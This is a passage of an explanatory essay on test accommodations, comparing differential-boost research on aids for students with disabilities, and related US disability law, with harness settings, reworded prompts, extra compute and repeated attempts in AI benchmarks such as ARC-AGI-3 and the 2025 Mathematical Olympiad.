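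A restricted collection prevents leaks only if the questions did not come from it. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources such as the PubMed database of medical papers, had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions. Its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts.

New questions about recent facts guard against both leaked answers and answers recalled from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days, such as a sports result, a software vulnerability or an earthquake. It leaves out widely reported events, which a model might have picked up through recent training. Reviewers searched for older pages that would answer each question and discarded the question if they found any. They also discarded any question that one of three independent searchers solved within 30 minutes.

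Without tools, every model scored below 2% on these questions, compared with up to 44.5% on the original BrowseComp. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the models ranked in a different order. People needed about as much effort for both sets, so the new questions do not seem harder in themselves. This is good evidence that memory had been contributing to scores on BrowseComp, which was meant to measure searching.

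The advantage does not last, because later models will train on text that includes the facts, and the questions are already public on Hugging Face. Evaluators have to keep writing new questions, as exam boards do, or withhold some. *The FACTS Leaderboard* kept half of its 2,104 closed-book questions private.

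## Accommodations and how their fairness is tested

A calculator or a reference book usually goes to every candidate, whereas an accommodation goes to only some. Giving one candidate extra time might be unfair to others who would also have scored higher with it. Educational researchers therefore run experiments to test whether an aid removes a barrier for the candidates who face it or makes the test easier for everyone. They look for a differential boost, which is a larger gain for candidates who face a barrier than for those who do not. *Multiple Constructs and Effects of Accommodations on Accommodated Test Scores* (Cawthon, Ho and colleagues, 2009) traces the idea to Phillips's 1994 article.

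### Two groups, two conditions, four averages

Suppose a mathematics test contains long word problems, and the aid is an adult who reads them aloud. Researchers recruit pupils with a reading disability and a comparison group without one. They test each group with and without the aid, which gives four average scores, and then calculate

boost = (B₁ − B₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

where B is the average for the group facing the barrier, C is the average for the comparison group, 0 means standard conditions and 1 means the aid. The table works through three invented cases, with scores out of 100.

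| Effect of the aid | Pupils facing the barrier | Comparison pupils | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a barrier | 52 → 64 (+12) | 70 → 71 (+1) | 11 |
| Lifts everyone equally | 52 → 60 (+8) | 70 → 78 (+8) | 0 |
| Helps both groups, one of them more | 52 → 64 (+12) | 70 → 75 (+5) | 7 |

The boost also equals how much the gap between the groups shrinks when both have the aid. The gap falls from 18 points to 7 if the aid removes a barrier, but stays at 18 if it raises everyone's scores equally.

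Examiners normally give the aid to only one group, which can hide the difference between these cases. With the aid that lifts everyone equally, pupils with disabilities would score 60 and the others, without it, 70. The gap would seem to have narrowed by 8 points, although the aid helped the pupils who received it no more than it would have helped the others. Examiners can see this only from the fourth average, the score of comparison pupils with the aid.

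*The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, a review by Sireci, Li and Scarpati for the US National Research Council, describes a small experiment by Kosciolek and Ysseldyke. Fourteen pupils in special education and 17 others, in grades three to five, took two equivalent forms of a reading test, one of them with an audiocassette that read the test aloud. Pupils in special education averaged 661.4 without the cassette and 691.6 with it. The others averaged 744.6 and 749.8. The boost, which is the difference between the two groups' gains, was therefore 30.2 − 5.2 = 25.0 points.

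With so few pupils, a gap of 25 points could easily be due to chance. The gain for pupils in special education fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Sireci and colleagues write that the results support using the aid, but in their summary table they list the experiment as showing no gain.

Researchers also have to separate the effect of the aid from that of practice. Kosciolek and Ysseldyke did this by varying which form came first. In a 2000 experiment on a Washington State mathematics test, Johnson gave 38 pupils with reading disabilities the read-aloud version first and the standard version one to three weeks later. They scored 19.64 points higher with the aid. Pupils without disabilities took the standard version first. Those retested with the read-aloud version gained 7.61 points, so the boost, the difference between the two gains, was about 12 points. Those who retook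 the standard version gained 2.29 points, probably from practice. Practice would have raised the read-aloud scores of pupils without disabilities and the standard scores of pupils with them, so the true boost may have been larger.

### How a ceiling can fake a boost

Comparison pupils who already score near the maximum have little room to improve. Suppose they average 48 on a 50-point test and pupils with disabilities average 30. If an aid raises the average for pupils with disabilities to 38, they gain at least 6 points more than the comparison pupils, who can gain at most 2. The comparison pupils might also have gained 8 points if the test had included enough harder questions.

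In a 1991 experiment, Runyan gave a reading test to 16 university students with learning disabilities and 15 without. She recorded their scores after the standard 20 minutes, then let them continue until they finished. The students with learning disabilities gained significantly from the extra time and the others did not. Zuriff later pointed out that anyone who had finished within 20 minutes had no questions left on which to gain. The result may therefore reflect who had finished more than who could benefit from extra time.

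The size of a boost can also depend on the scale, even when nobody is near the maximum. If one group rises from 50% correct to 60% and the comparison group rises from 90% to 94%, the boost is 6 percentage points. But the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of 1.5 in the first group and about 1.7 in the comparison group, so the comparison group gained more on that scale. The Imperial College results on open-book exams had the same ambiguity. Researchers can reduce it by using a test with questions hard enough for both groups and checking whether the boost survives a change of scale.

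### The strict hypothesis and the weaker one

Under the strict version of the interaction hypothesis, an accommodation helps candidates who need it and does not help others. (In statistics, an interaction is an effect whose size depends on something else, here the candidate's group.) Zuriff called this the maximum potential thesis because it assumes that candidates without disabilities already perform as well as they can under standard conditions. The weaker version allows both groups to gain but requires the group facing the barrier to gain more. Sireci and colleagues proposed it because it matched the most common pattern in the experiments they reviewed.

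The choice matters for the candidates who do not get the aid. If the strict hypothesis is true, they lose nothing by going without it. In the invented case where the aid helps both groups, the comparison pupils each lose 5 points, which could matter a great deal if they are competing for the same university places.

Sireci and colleagues argue that such a result does not make the accommodation unfair, because the standard conditions may be too strict for everyone. That is a good reason to give the aid to all pupils, with or without disabilities. In *Validity Issues in Accommodating NAEP Reading Tests*, Sireci (2004) argues that if a time limit lowers scores on a test that is not meant to measure speed, giving extra time to only some students is unfair to the rest. The obvious solution is a longer limit for everyone. Test designers call this approach universal design, and Sireci and colleagues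 compare it to closed captions on televisions, which manufacturers added for deaf viewers and which now help anyone watching in a noisy airport.

### What the experiments found

Sireci and colleagues found more than 150 papers on accommodations, but only 38 studies analysed data from accommodated tests, and 21 of those assigned candidates to conditions at random. Their table of experiments on students with disabilities has 14 entries. They judged that six supported the interaction hypothesis, two partly supported it and six did not. Some of the six support only the weaker version of the hypothesis. In Weston's experiment, for example, having a mathematics test read aloud raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations for students with learning disabilities and by 0.31 for students without disabilities.

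Counting verdicts this way is crude, since the experiments covered different aids, tests and disabilities. *A Meta-Analysis of Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (Vanchu-Orosco, 2012) instead combined 119 effects from 34 studies. Accommodations raised the scores of students with disabilities by an average of 0.30 standard deviations and those of other students by 0.17. The larger gain would move a student from the middle of a group to about the 62nd percentile, and the smaller to about the 57th.

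Vanchu-Orosco interprets this as support for differential boost, which is reasonable for the weaker version. But the average boost is only 0.13 standard deviations, and the comparison students also made a statistically significant gain, which is evidence against the strict version. Chiu and Pearson's earlier meta-analysis of 20 studies found average gains of 0.16 for the target students and 0.06 for the comparison students, a boost of 0.10.

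Gains varied widely around these averages. Vanchu-Orosco tried to explain why students with disabilities gained more in some studies than in others. Characteristics of the test accounted for 35% of the variation in gains, characteristics of the students for 22%, and the accommodation itself for only 7%. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether an accommodation such as extra time is fair without specifying the test and the students.

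Few recent studies compare how accommodations affect students with and without disabilities. *A Summary of the Research on the Effects of K–12 Test Accommodations*, one of the regular reviews by the National Center on Educational Outcomes (NCEO) at the University of Minnesota, includes 13 studies from 2023. Only one made this comparison, and eight had fewer than 50 participants. Researchers now focus more on how schools use accommodations and what teachers and students think of them. NCEO recommends renewed research on whether scores are comparable.

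### Extra time

Vanchu-Orosco found that timing accommodations raised the scores of students with disabilities by 0.47 standard deviations, about twice the 0.22 for changes in how a test presents its questions. A larger gain for these students does not necessarily mean a larger gain relative to other students. In Chiu and Pearson's analysis, extra time raised scores by 0.37 for students with disabilities and 0.30 for the others, a difference of only 0.07.

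Zuriff's review of five experiments found the same pattern. Students with learning disabilities did better with extra time in 31 of 32 comparisons, but students without disabilities also did better in half of them. Most of the comparisons used a reading test with a tight time limit, on which almost anyone would benefit from more time. All six comparisons that used the ACT, an American college-admission test, supported the strict hypothesis, but none of the four that used the GRE did.

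Data from the SAT show how hard it is to estimate a boost without an experiment. Camara, Copeland and Rothschild examined students who took the SAT twice in the 1990s. Students with learning disabilities who had standard time first and extended time later gained 44.6 points on the verbal section and 38.1 on mathematics. Students without disabilities who had standard time both times gained 12.9 and 11.8 points. The comparison has no average for students without disabilities who had extra time.

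A separate study by Bridgeman and two colleagues estimated that students without disabilities would gain about 10 verbal points and 20 mathematics points from having 50% more time. Subtracting these estimates and the usual gain from retaking the test leaves a boost of about 22 verbal points (44.6 − 12.9 − 10) and 6 mathematics points (38.1 − 11.8 − 20). These figures are rough because they combine separate studies and the amount of extra time differed. Students who sought extra time after one attempt may also have had a disappointing first score, and would then have been likely to improve anyway.

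The result can also depend on the comparison group. Huesman and Frisbie gave sixth-graders extra time on a reading test that reports scores as grade levels. Pupils with learning disabilities gained 0.61 of a grade. Pupils without disabilities gained 0.38 in one district and 0.09 in another, where scores were already much higher. The extra gain for pupils with learning disabilities was therefore 0.23 or 0.52 of a grade, depending on the comparison district.

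Cawthon and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that extra time helps most on tasks with heavy language demands. On mathematics tests, it gave students with disabilities a special advantage on complex problems that involved reading and writing, but not on simple computation. On the SAT mathematics section, students of medium mathematical ability gained most, whether or not they had disabilities, and students of low ability did not benefit, so extra time seems to help people who know how to solve a problem but have not finished it.

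### Reading aloud

A mathematics test usually requires reading but isn't meant to measure it, and several experiments found that reading the questions aloud helped pupils with disabilities more than others. In an experiment by Tindal and colleagues, the scores of fourth-graders with disabilities rose by 0.76 standard deviations, while those of the others fell by 0.20. Weston found that reading aloud helped more on word problems than on plain calculations, and helped good readers less, as we would expect if it works by removing a reading barrier.

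The results for reading tests are less consistent. McKevitt and Elliott gave 79 eighth-graders a reading test with and without an audio recording, and neither students with disabilities nor those without did significantly better with it. Meloy, Deville and Frisbie randomly assigned middle-school students to read-aloud or standard versions of four tests, including reading. Students with a reading disability scored about 0.75 standard deviations higher with the aid, and those without one about 0.50 higher. The 0.25 difference between these gains was not statistically significant, and the researchers advised against general use of the aid.

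This experiment was too small to settle whether a boost existed. Only 68 of the students had a reading disability. If half of each group received the aid, the standard error of the boost would be roughly

√(1/34 + 1/34 + 1/99 + 1/99) ≈ 0.28

standard deviations, so only a boost of more than about 0.55 would have been statistically significant. An experiment needs many more students to measure a difference between two gains than to measure either gain alone, and much of the research on accommodations has used small groups.

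Because there is so little experimental evidence, Sireci's objection to reading aloud on reading tests still rests mainly on how the tested skill is defined. He accepts that some students with reading disabilities may need the aid, but says that examiners should not combine their scores with scores from standard administrations.

In a Texas experiment, researchers randomly assigned third-graders with dyslexia who had difficulty decoding words, and average decoders, to take the state reading test under standard or accommodated conditions. In the accommodated version, an adult read aloud only the proper nouns and the question stems, and pupils took the test over two sessions. Only the pupils with decoding problems benefited, and their odds of passing were seven times as high with the accommodations. That would raise a pass rate of 30%, for example, to 75%.

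This is among the clearest results in favour of the strict hypothesis, probably for two reasons. The researchers selected pupils by the specific difficulty that the aid addressed, whereas many studies group students with very different disabilities. The aid also left pupils to read the passages themselves, so it took over much less of the target skill than a recording of the whole test would have. The design cannot show how much of the gain came from the reading help and how much from the second session.

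### Why a boost does not settle the matter

The four averages show who gained from an aid but not which skill produced the new scores. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) illustrates this with a spelling test in which pupils write down words they hear. On a later test of equal difficulty, they may ask for a dictionary. If pupils still learning English score higher with the dictionary and native speakers do not, the result satisfies even the strict hypothesis, but the test no longer measures spelling. Possible reasons native speakers did not gain are that they were already near the top of the scale or did not bother to ask for a dictionary.

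An unusually large gain from an accommodation can be a warning sign. Sireci and colleagues describe research on Kentucky's state tests in which some students with intellectual disabilities who received accommodations outscored students without disabilities, a result the researchers considered implausible. Some of the help may have given students answers as well as access to the test.

An accommodation does not need to produce a boost to be fair either, as the larger-print example showed. The National Research Council raises the same question about plainer wording that helps native speakers as well as pupils still learning English.

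Dembitzer and Kettler's approach in *Testing Adaptations* starts with an analysis of skills. That analysis would rule out the dictionary without an experiment, because looking up a word does the spelling for the pupil. An experiment is then useful for deciding who should have an aid that passes the analysis.

| Does the aid leave the target skill to the candidate? | Larger gain for the group facing the barrier | Equal gains for both groups |
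|---|---|---|
| Yes | Give it to candidates who face the barrier, and consider giving it to everyone if others gain too | Give it to everyone or to nobody |
| No | Treat it as a modification and do not pool the scores | Treat it as a modification and do not pool the scores |

Experts analysing the skills involved can disagree about which ones an aid takes over. The National Research Council therefore recommends checking whether accommodated and standard scores have the same relationship to an outside measure of the same ability. Weston compared scores with teachers' ratings of pupils' mathematical skills and found slight support for the idea that read-aloud scores were more accurate. However, school grades and teachers' ratings are not very reliable, so a weak relationship may result from errors in the outside measure.

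College grades can show whether an accommodation gives too much help, which a differential boost cannot do because too much help for one group also increases the boost. Research in the 1980s examined students with disabilities who had up to 12 hours for an SAT that normally took about three. Students who reported learning disabilities earned lower college grades than their SAT scores predicted, and the gap grew with the amount of extra time. Their college grades did match their high-school grades. The researchers concluded that very long time limits had probably raised SAT scores more than was needed to make up for the disability.

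Later SAT research also found that scores earned with extended time overpredicted first-year grades, but mainly for men. Sireci and colleagues add that many students with learning disabilities got better grades than predicted. The average may justify reviewing the time limits, but it is weak evidence of whether any particular student had too much time.

### Deciding for one candidate

Schools have to decide which pupils get accommodations, but in a study of about 1,200 students, Helwig and Tindal found that teachers could not identify those who would benefit from having a test read aloud. Most students in the comparisons, with or without disabilities, did better under standard conditions.

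Fuchs and colleagues applied differential boost to individual pupils. They gave pupils without disabilities short tests with and without each aid, then calculated the average gain and its standard deviation. A pupil with a learning disability received the aid on the main test only if their own gain exceeded the average plus one standard deviation, after a statistical correction for unusually high or low scores. For example, if pupils without disabilities gained 3 points on average with a standard deviation of 4, the threshold before correction would be 7. Teachers recommended accommodations for many more pupils than qualified under this method. A single pupil's gain on a short test is a noisy measure, so the method will miss some pupils who need help.

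### The tests in American law

What American disability law requires of an exam also depends on what the exam is meant to measure. Section 36.309 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations (28 CFR 36.309), which implements part of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), applies to private organizations whose exams are used for admission to education, professional licensing and similar purposes. They must choose and administer an exam so as to best ensure that the results reflect a candidate's aptitude, achievement or whatever else the exam claims to measure, rather than impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, unless the exam claims to measure those skills. For example, a law exam may not penalize a candidate for poor eyesight, but an eyesight test for pilots may.

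The rule also requires examiners to provide suitable aids, which can include readers for candidates with visual impairments or learning disabilities. Examiners can refuse a particular aid if they show that it would fundamentally alter the measurement of the skills or knowledge being tested, or would impose an undue burden. This resembles the distinction between accommodation and modification, but the law puts the burden of proof on the examiner.

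A federal appeals court applied the rule to NCBE, the developer of the bar exam, in *Enyart v. National Conference of Bar Examiners* (2011). Stephanie Enyart, a legally blind law graduate, wanted to take two NCBE tests on a computer with software that magnified the text and read it aloud. NCBE offered alternatives, including a human reader and magnifying equipment. The court upheld preliminary orders that NCBE allow the software, because the rule requires the arrangement that best ensures an accurate result, a higher standard than reasonableness.

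The Supreme Court's best-known discussion of fundamental alteration is in *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001). Casey Martin, a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder that made walking painful and dangerous, asked to use a cart in tournaments where the organizer required players to walk. The ADA required the organizer to make reasonable modifications unless they would fundamentally alter the nature of the competition.

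The Court said that a change could fundamentally alter a competition in two ways. It could alter an aspect of the game so essential that the change would be unacceptable even if it applied to every player, such as doubling the size of the hole. Or it could be a minor change that gave the player with a disability an advantage over others as well as access to the competition. The Court ruled for Martin by seven votes to two. It held that the essence of golf is making shots, and noted that the organizer allowed carts in some of its other events. It also accepted the trial court's findings that walking the course did not cause significant fatigue, and that Martin suffered more fatigue with a cart than his competitors did from walking.

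Both parts of this reasoning apply to exams. Reading the words aloud on a decoding test would be unacceptable even if every candidate had the aid, because it replaces the skill being tested. Extra time on a knowledge test doesn't replace that skill, but 12 hours might give a candidate an advantage as well as access. The Court judged Martin's cart by comparing his fatigue with that of other players, and the SAT researchers used college grades to judge whether extra time had done more than offset a disability. An examiner can't tell from the size of a score gain alone whether an accommodation provided access or an advantage.

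In dissent, Justice Scalia argued that the rules of a game are arbitrary, so no court can say which of them are essential. This objection has less force against exams, because a licensing exam serves a purpose beyond the exam, and examiners can ask what a safe physician or a competent lawyer must be able to do. They do have to ask, because a board that has never decided whether its exam is meant to measure speed would find it hard to show that extra time alters what the exam measures.

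## Reformatting, harnesses and extra attempts as accommodations for AI systems

Examiners and AI evaluators both have to decide what a test measures before they can decide which aids to allow. An evaluator may turn a picture into text, reword a question, help the model keep track of a long task, give it more computation, or count the best of several attempts. Lovett's rule about access skills and target skills covers all of these, but it is harder to apply to models because evaluators often change several conditions at once and nobody diagnoses a model before a test.

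### Turning images into text

A model may miss a physics question because it misreads the diagram. Typing out the labels and lengths works much like large print, since the model still has to do the physics. On a test of reading charts, a typed table of the values would do the model's task for it. Even with the physics diagram, whoever types the transcript has to decide which details matter, and that decision may be part of solving the problem.

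The same question arises in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes games without instructions, in which players must discover the rules and the goal by acting. Each frame is a 64-by-64 grid of cells. Human testers played in an app, but models in the official tests receive each frame as text.

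The text is an accommodation by Lovett's rule, because the games are meant to test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, not eyesight. It contains every cell but does not identify which cells form a wall or a key. But the text may create a new difficulty. Two cells that touch vertically are about 64 characters apart, so the model has to reconstruct shapes, such as a corridor, that a person sees at a glance. Some teams therefore send pictures as well. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested VISTA, a harness that gives the model raw images and tools for inspecting individual pixels.

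Conversion can also go too far by doing part of the modelling for the model. This happens if a harness turns the state of a game into Python variables and a programmer decided in advance that one of them should hold the player's position. A model that works out for itself that it needs such a variable, and writes it in code, has done that modelling itself.

### Rewriting the question

Rewording improves a test when the original wording was flawed. MedCalc-Bench's standard prompt omits the rule about which hospital admission to use, so adding the rule for every model would repair the questions. Rewording is harder to justify if only one candidate receives the new version or if the new wording supplies part of what the test scores.

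OpenAI ran its September 2026 flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on the coding benchmark FrontierCode with an added message. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the message told the model to avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated clean-up, and to follow the conventions of the existing code. OpenAI says that it did not optimize the message for the benchmark and that its coding product, Codex, includes a similar one. Astra scored 64.5% on the extended version of the benchmark, against 60.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The footnote covers only Astra. If Sol ran without the message, the instructions may account for some of the 3.9-point gap. Scores obtained with the message are better evidence about Codex, whose users get a similar one, than about the model's own judgment, which includes knowing not to clutter a project.

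Mathematics problems can require more drastic rewriting. Some developers use Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl reports that the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and that ByteDance's system solved four. People had to restate the questions to suit the systems, which also needed days to finish.

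Restating a problem formally can reveal its answer. If a problem asks for the smallest number with some property, the formal theorem may have to state that the number is, say, 7. If a person fills in the 7, the system only has to prove it, whereas a student has to find it first. But a proof assistant can then check the proof, which makes grading far more reliable. Formal restatement can therefore reduce one source of irrelevant variance while removing part of the target skill.

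### Managing a long context in ARC-AGI-3

A game in ARC-AGI-3 can last for hundreds of frames, and the harness determines how much of that history the model sees. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the official harness as of July 2026. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action but kept its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see only about the last 42 frames.

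In September ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every provider, in which the model selects the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that the provider designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction, which condenses a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning.

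ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings on games from its Semi-Private set. It does not publish these games but has to send them to the provider's servers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
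| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column, so they come from different effort settings. At every setting, the Adapter scored much higher and its runs cost less.

These results do not separate the effects of the two features. At the "none" setting, the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, yet the Adapter still raised the score by 61.5 points, so compaction may account for much of the gain, at least at that setting. An evaluator would need to switch on one feature at a time to measure how much each contributes.

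ARC Prize argues that Standard scores can be compared because every provider's model faces the same interface. It also believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Astra's notes support the view that the test is meaningful. The model invented a compact shorthand for objects, coordinates and planned moves. Evaluators can read and judge the notes, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the preserved reasoning in the same way.

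OpenAI argues for its own settings on the grounds that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and its products keep it too. Deleting the reasoning after every move therefore puts a model in a situation it would not meet in training or in use. The human comparison partly supports OpenAI, since ARC Prize's human testers could remember their thinking between moves. But they had no scratch pad, whereas the Standard harness lets a model keep written notes.

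François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that developers build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that are open to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He concedes that providers will then use different settings, and accepts this if they clearly report the settings and cost.

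Chollet's distinction is useful, but a general-purpose feature can still perform the skill being tested. The College Board bars CAS calculators from the SAT even though they are general-purpose products. It matters more whether ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test deciding what to remember. That is not one of the four abilities that ARC Prize lists, which suggests that the Adapter is an accommodation. But one of the four is modelling, which means turning raw observations into a model of how the game works, and writing a good note about a rule is close to that. On balance, the Adapter score seems better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The Standard score is better evidence of how Astra compares with other providers' models and how well it condenses what it has learned into notes.

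OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI noted in a footnote to the launch post that Astra ran with two changed settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. Sol's score also depends heavily on the harness. On the 25 public games, it scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with preserved reasoning and compaction.

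### When the harness supplies the strategy

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that Sol scored 85.1% on the same 25 games with a harness that let it write Python code to simulate each game and store what it learned. The NVIDIA researchers also gave it a 50-line "skill", a set of written instructions for building a model of the game's world. The 13.3% and 85.1% scores alone don't show how much each aid contributed.

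The written instructions are the hardest to defend as an accommodation, because they tell the model how to approach an unfamiliar game, which the benchmark is meant to test. A code interpreter is closer to a calculator. When ARC Prize tested Astra in PRO-LONG, another harness with an interpreter, the model wrote its own maze solver for one game and later added programs for combat and moving guards. The model chose this method itself, but the programs did searching that a human player does mentally. ARC Prize therefore treats PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

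In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A harness that only removed a general barrier, such as trouble reading the grid, should have helped on both. Two games are a very small sample, and the unfamiliar one may have been harder, but a drop of this size suggests that the harness contained a strategy for the known game.

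Adding features to a harness does not guarantee that a model benefits from them. *Continual-ARC* (2026) returns models to tasks they have seen before, so that a model with a good memory could reuse its earlier solution. One agent wrote down a rule for every task, but its harness showed it only six stored entries at a time, selected before the next task was known. The agent saw the right rule on only 40 of 154 returns. The harness also kept entries for later sessions only if the agent marked them as global. The prompt explained this, but the agent never marked any. *Continual-ARC* attributes this to both the model's judgment and the prompts. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a competition entry that scored best with all of its extra machinery switched off.

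An evaluator who finds no gain from a memory feature should therefore check whether the stored notes reached the model, just as Gurram checked whether tools had run. If the notes did not reach it, the model was tested without the feature, like a student who was approved for a reader but never got one.

### More time and computation

Examiners measure extra time in minutes, but minutes mean less for a model because a developer can run many copies at once and get through months of work in an afternoon. An evaluator could instead limit the tokens the model produces, the actions it takes, or the money it spends, and each limit would favour different systems.

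In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. In the Adapter, every score was close to 100%, so effort hardly mattered. Longer thinking seems to have partly made up for what the Standard harness discarded, since the model had to work the game out again on every turn. However, the model scored higher at "none" than at "low" in the Standard harness. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so this could be noise or a real effect of the setting.

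The Adapter, which gives the model more help, also used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times faster on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses. A tight spending limit could therefore widen the gap between the harnesses, because the other one makes the model repeat its reasoning and would reach the limit first. ARC Prize's policy limits spending to $10,000 per run, but all twelve Astra runs cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791, so ARC Prize evidently made an exception.

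Sireci's argument about time limits applies fairly directly to AI benchmarks. If a benchmark is not meant to measure efficiency, the limit should be generous for every system. ARC-AGI-3 does measure one kind of efficiency, because its score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with the median for people who completed the level. Extra thinking between actions does not distort this measure, but extra practice in the game would, because the model could learn the rules without the practice actions counting against its score.

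### The best of many attempts

Evaluators sometimes let a model try each task several times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that solves half of its tasks at the first attempt would solve about 94% within four.

Repeated attempts at a task are not independent. On SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If attempts were independent, Astra would have solved 99.98% within four and Sol 96.2%. Astra came close to that prediction, but Sol fell far short because it tended to fail the same tasks again. Extra attempts solved roughly 93% of the tasks that Astra missed at first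 and 29% of those that Sol missed. They can therefore widen the gap between two models, or narrow it if the better one has no room to improve.

Whether repeated attempts are fair depends on whether the user can recognize a success. An attacker who writes a program to break into a computer can see whether it worked and try again if it didn't, so the success rate within four attempts is a suitable measure of the threat from hackers. A patient given four different diagnoses, one of them correct, cannot tell which to believe. Counting that case as solved credits the model with picking the correct diagnosis, when the grader picked it using the answer key.

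If the system compares its own attempts and submits one, the selection is part of its performance. Riehl objects that this still gives models an advantage over Olympiad contestants, and compares it to several students who work separately and then meet to submit the best solution. Her comparison matters if the claim is that a model beat individual students, but less if the claim is that a system can produce a correct proof.

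Developers can also select among whole test runs. OpenAI's launch post reports each model's highest score at any effort setting. If a model's true score were 60% at each of six settings and chance moved each result by a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the six results would average nearly 64%. Selecting the best result hardly affects Astra's 99.9% in the Adapter, since the six scores average 98.3%, but it could reverse the order of two models a few points apart. The Next Web quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use the term "benchmaxxing" for re-running evaluations under new conditions until the score improves. Not every late change is benchmaxxing, and OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, the harness and the run.

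Extra attempts can also be mistaken for a better harness. Some agents revise their own notes and tools as they replay a game, and their scores rise. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* uses a control in which the agent keeps playing with a fixed harness until its budget runs out. An advantage over this control is better evidence that the revisions helped than the rise in scores alone.

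### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao, a former Olympiad gold medallist, posted a thread about how much Olympiad results depend on test conditions. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces it. Olympiad contestants work alone with pen and paper, and have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Tao imagined seven changes to these rules. The table lists an AI counterpart for each change and the effect it would have on the test. Both columns are interpretation added to Tao's list.

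| Tao's change | Counterpart for AI systems | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Students get several days per question | longer runs, or many copies at once | the work is still the student's, but speed no longer counts |
| The team leader rewrites the questions | reworded prompts or translation into Lean | harmless unless the new wording contains part of the solution |
| Students may use algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks or the internet | tool access | removes recall and calculation, and may supply a solution |
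| The six students work together | several copies that exchange partial results | measures a team |
| The leader suggests approaches and steers students away from dead ends | hints in the prompt, or human intervention | supplies part of the target skill |
| The leader submits only the best solution | selection among many attempts | adds the leader's judgment |
| The leader withdraws a team that fails | unpublished failures | makes the published results unrepresentative |

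Tao argued that students who might not reliably reach a bronze medal under normal rules could reliably reach gold under some modified rules. He declined to comment on any AI result whose developer had not disclosed the method in advance, and said he had no particular result in mind.

OpenAI announced a score of 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal, right after the Olympiad's closing ceremony. Google DeepMind announced the same score the following Monday. OpenAI said its experimental model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, read the official problem statements and used no tools or internet. Three former medallists graded the proofs and had to agree on every score. These conditions rule out several of Tao's changes. But OpenAI's researchers credited the result partly to greater use of computation during the test, and did not say how much the model used or how many attempts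 it made.

Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several possible solutions in parallel and can combine them. It also reported giving Gemini more thinking time, a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and general hints on how to approach Olympiad questions. The added thinking time did not necessarily exceed the hours students had. Students also study past solutions and general tips, sometimes for years, but they cannot take the collection into the exam, so in this respect Gemini worked under open-book conditions.

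Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed that DeepMind's solutions had earned 35 points and praised their clarity. But nobody invigilated the exam, and Riehl also quotes him as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computation, any human involvement, and whether anyone could reproduce the results.

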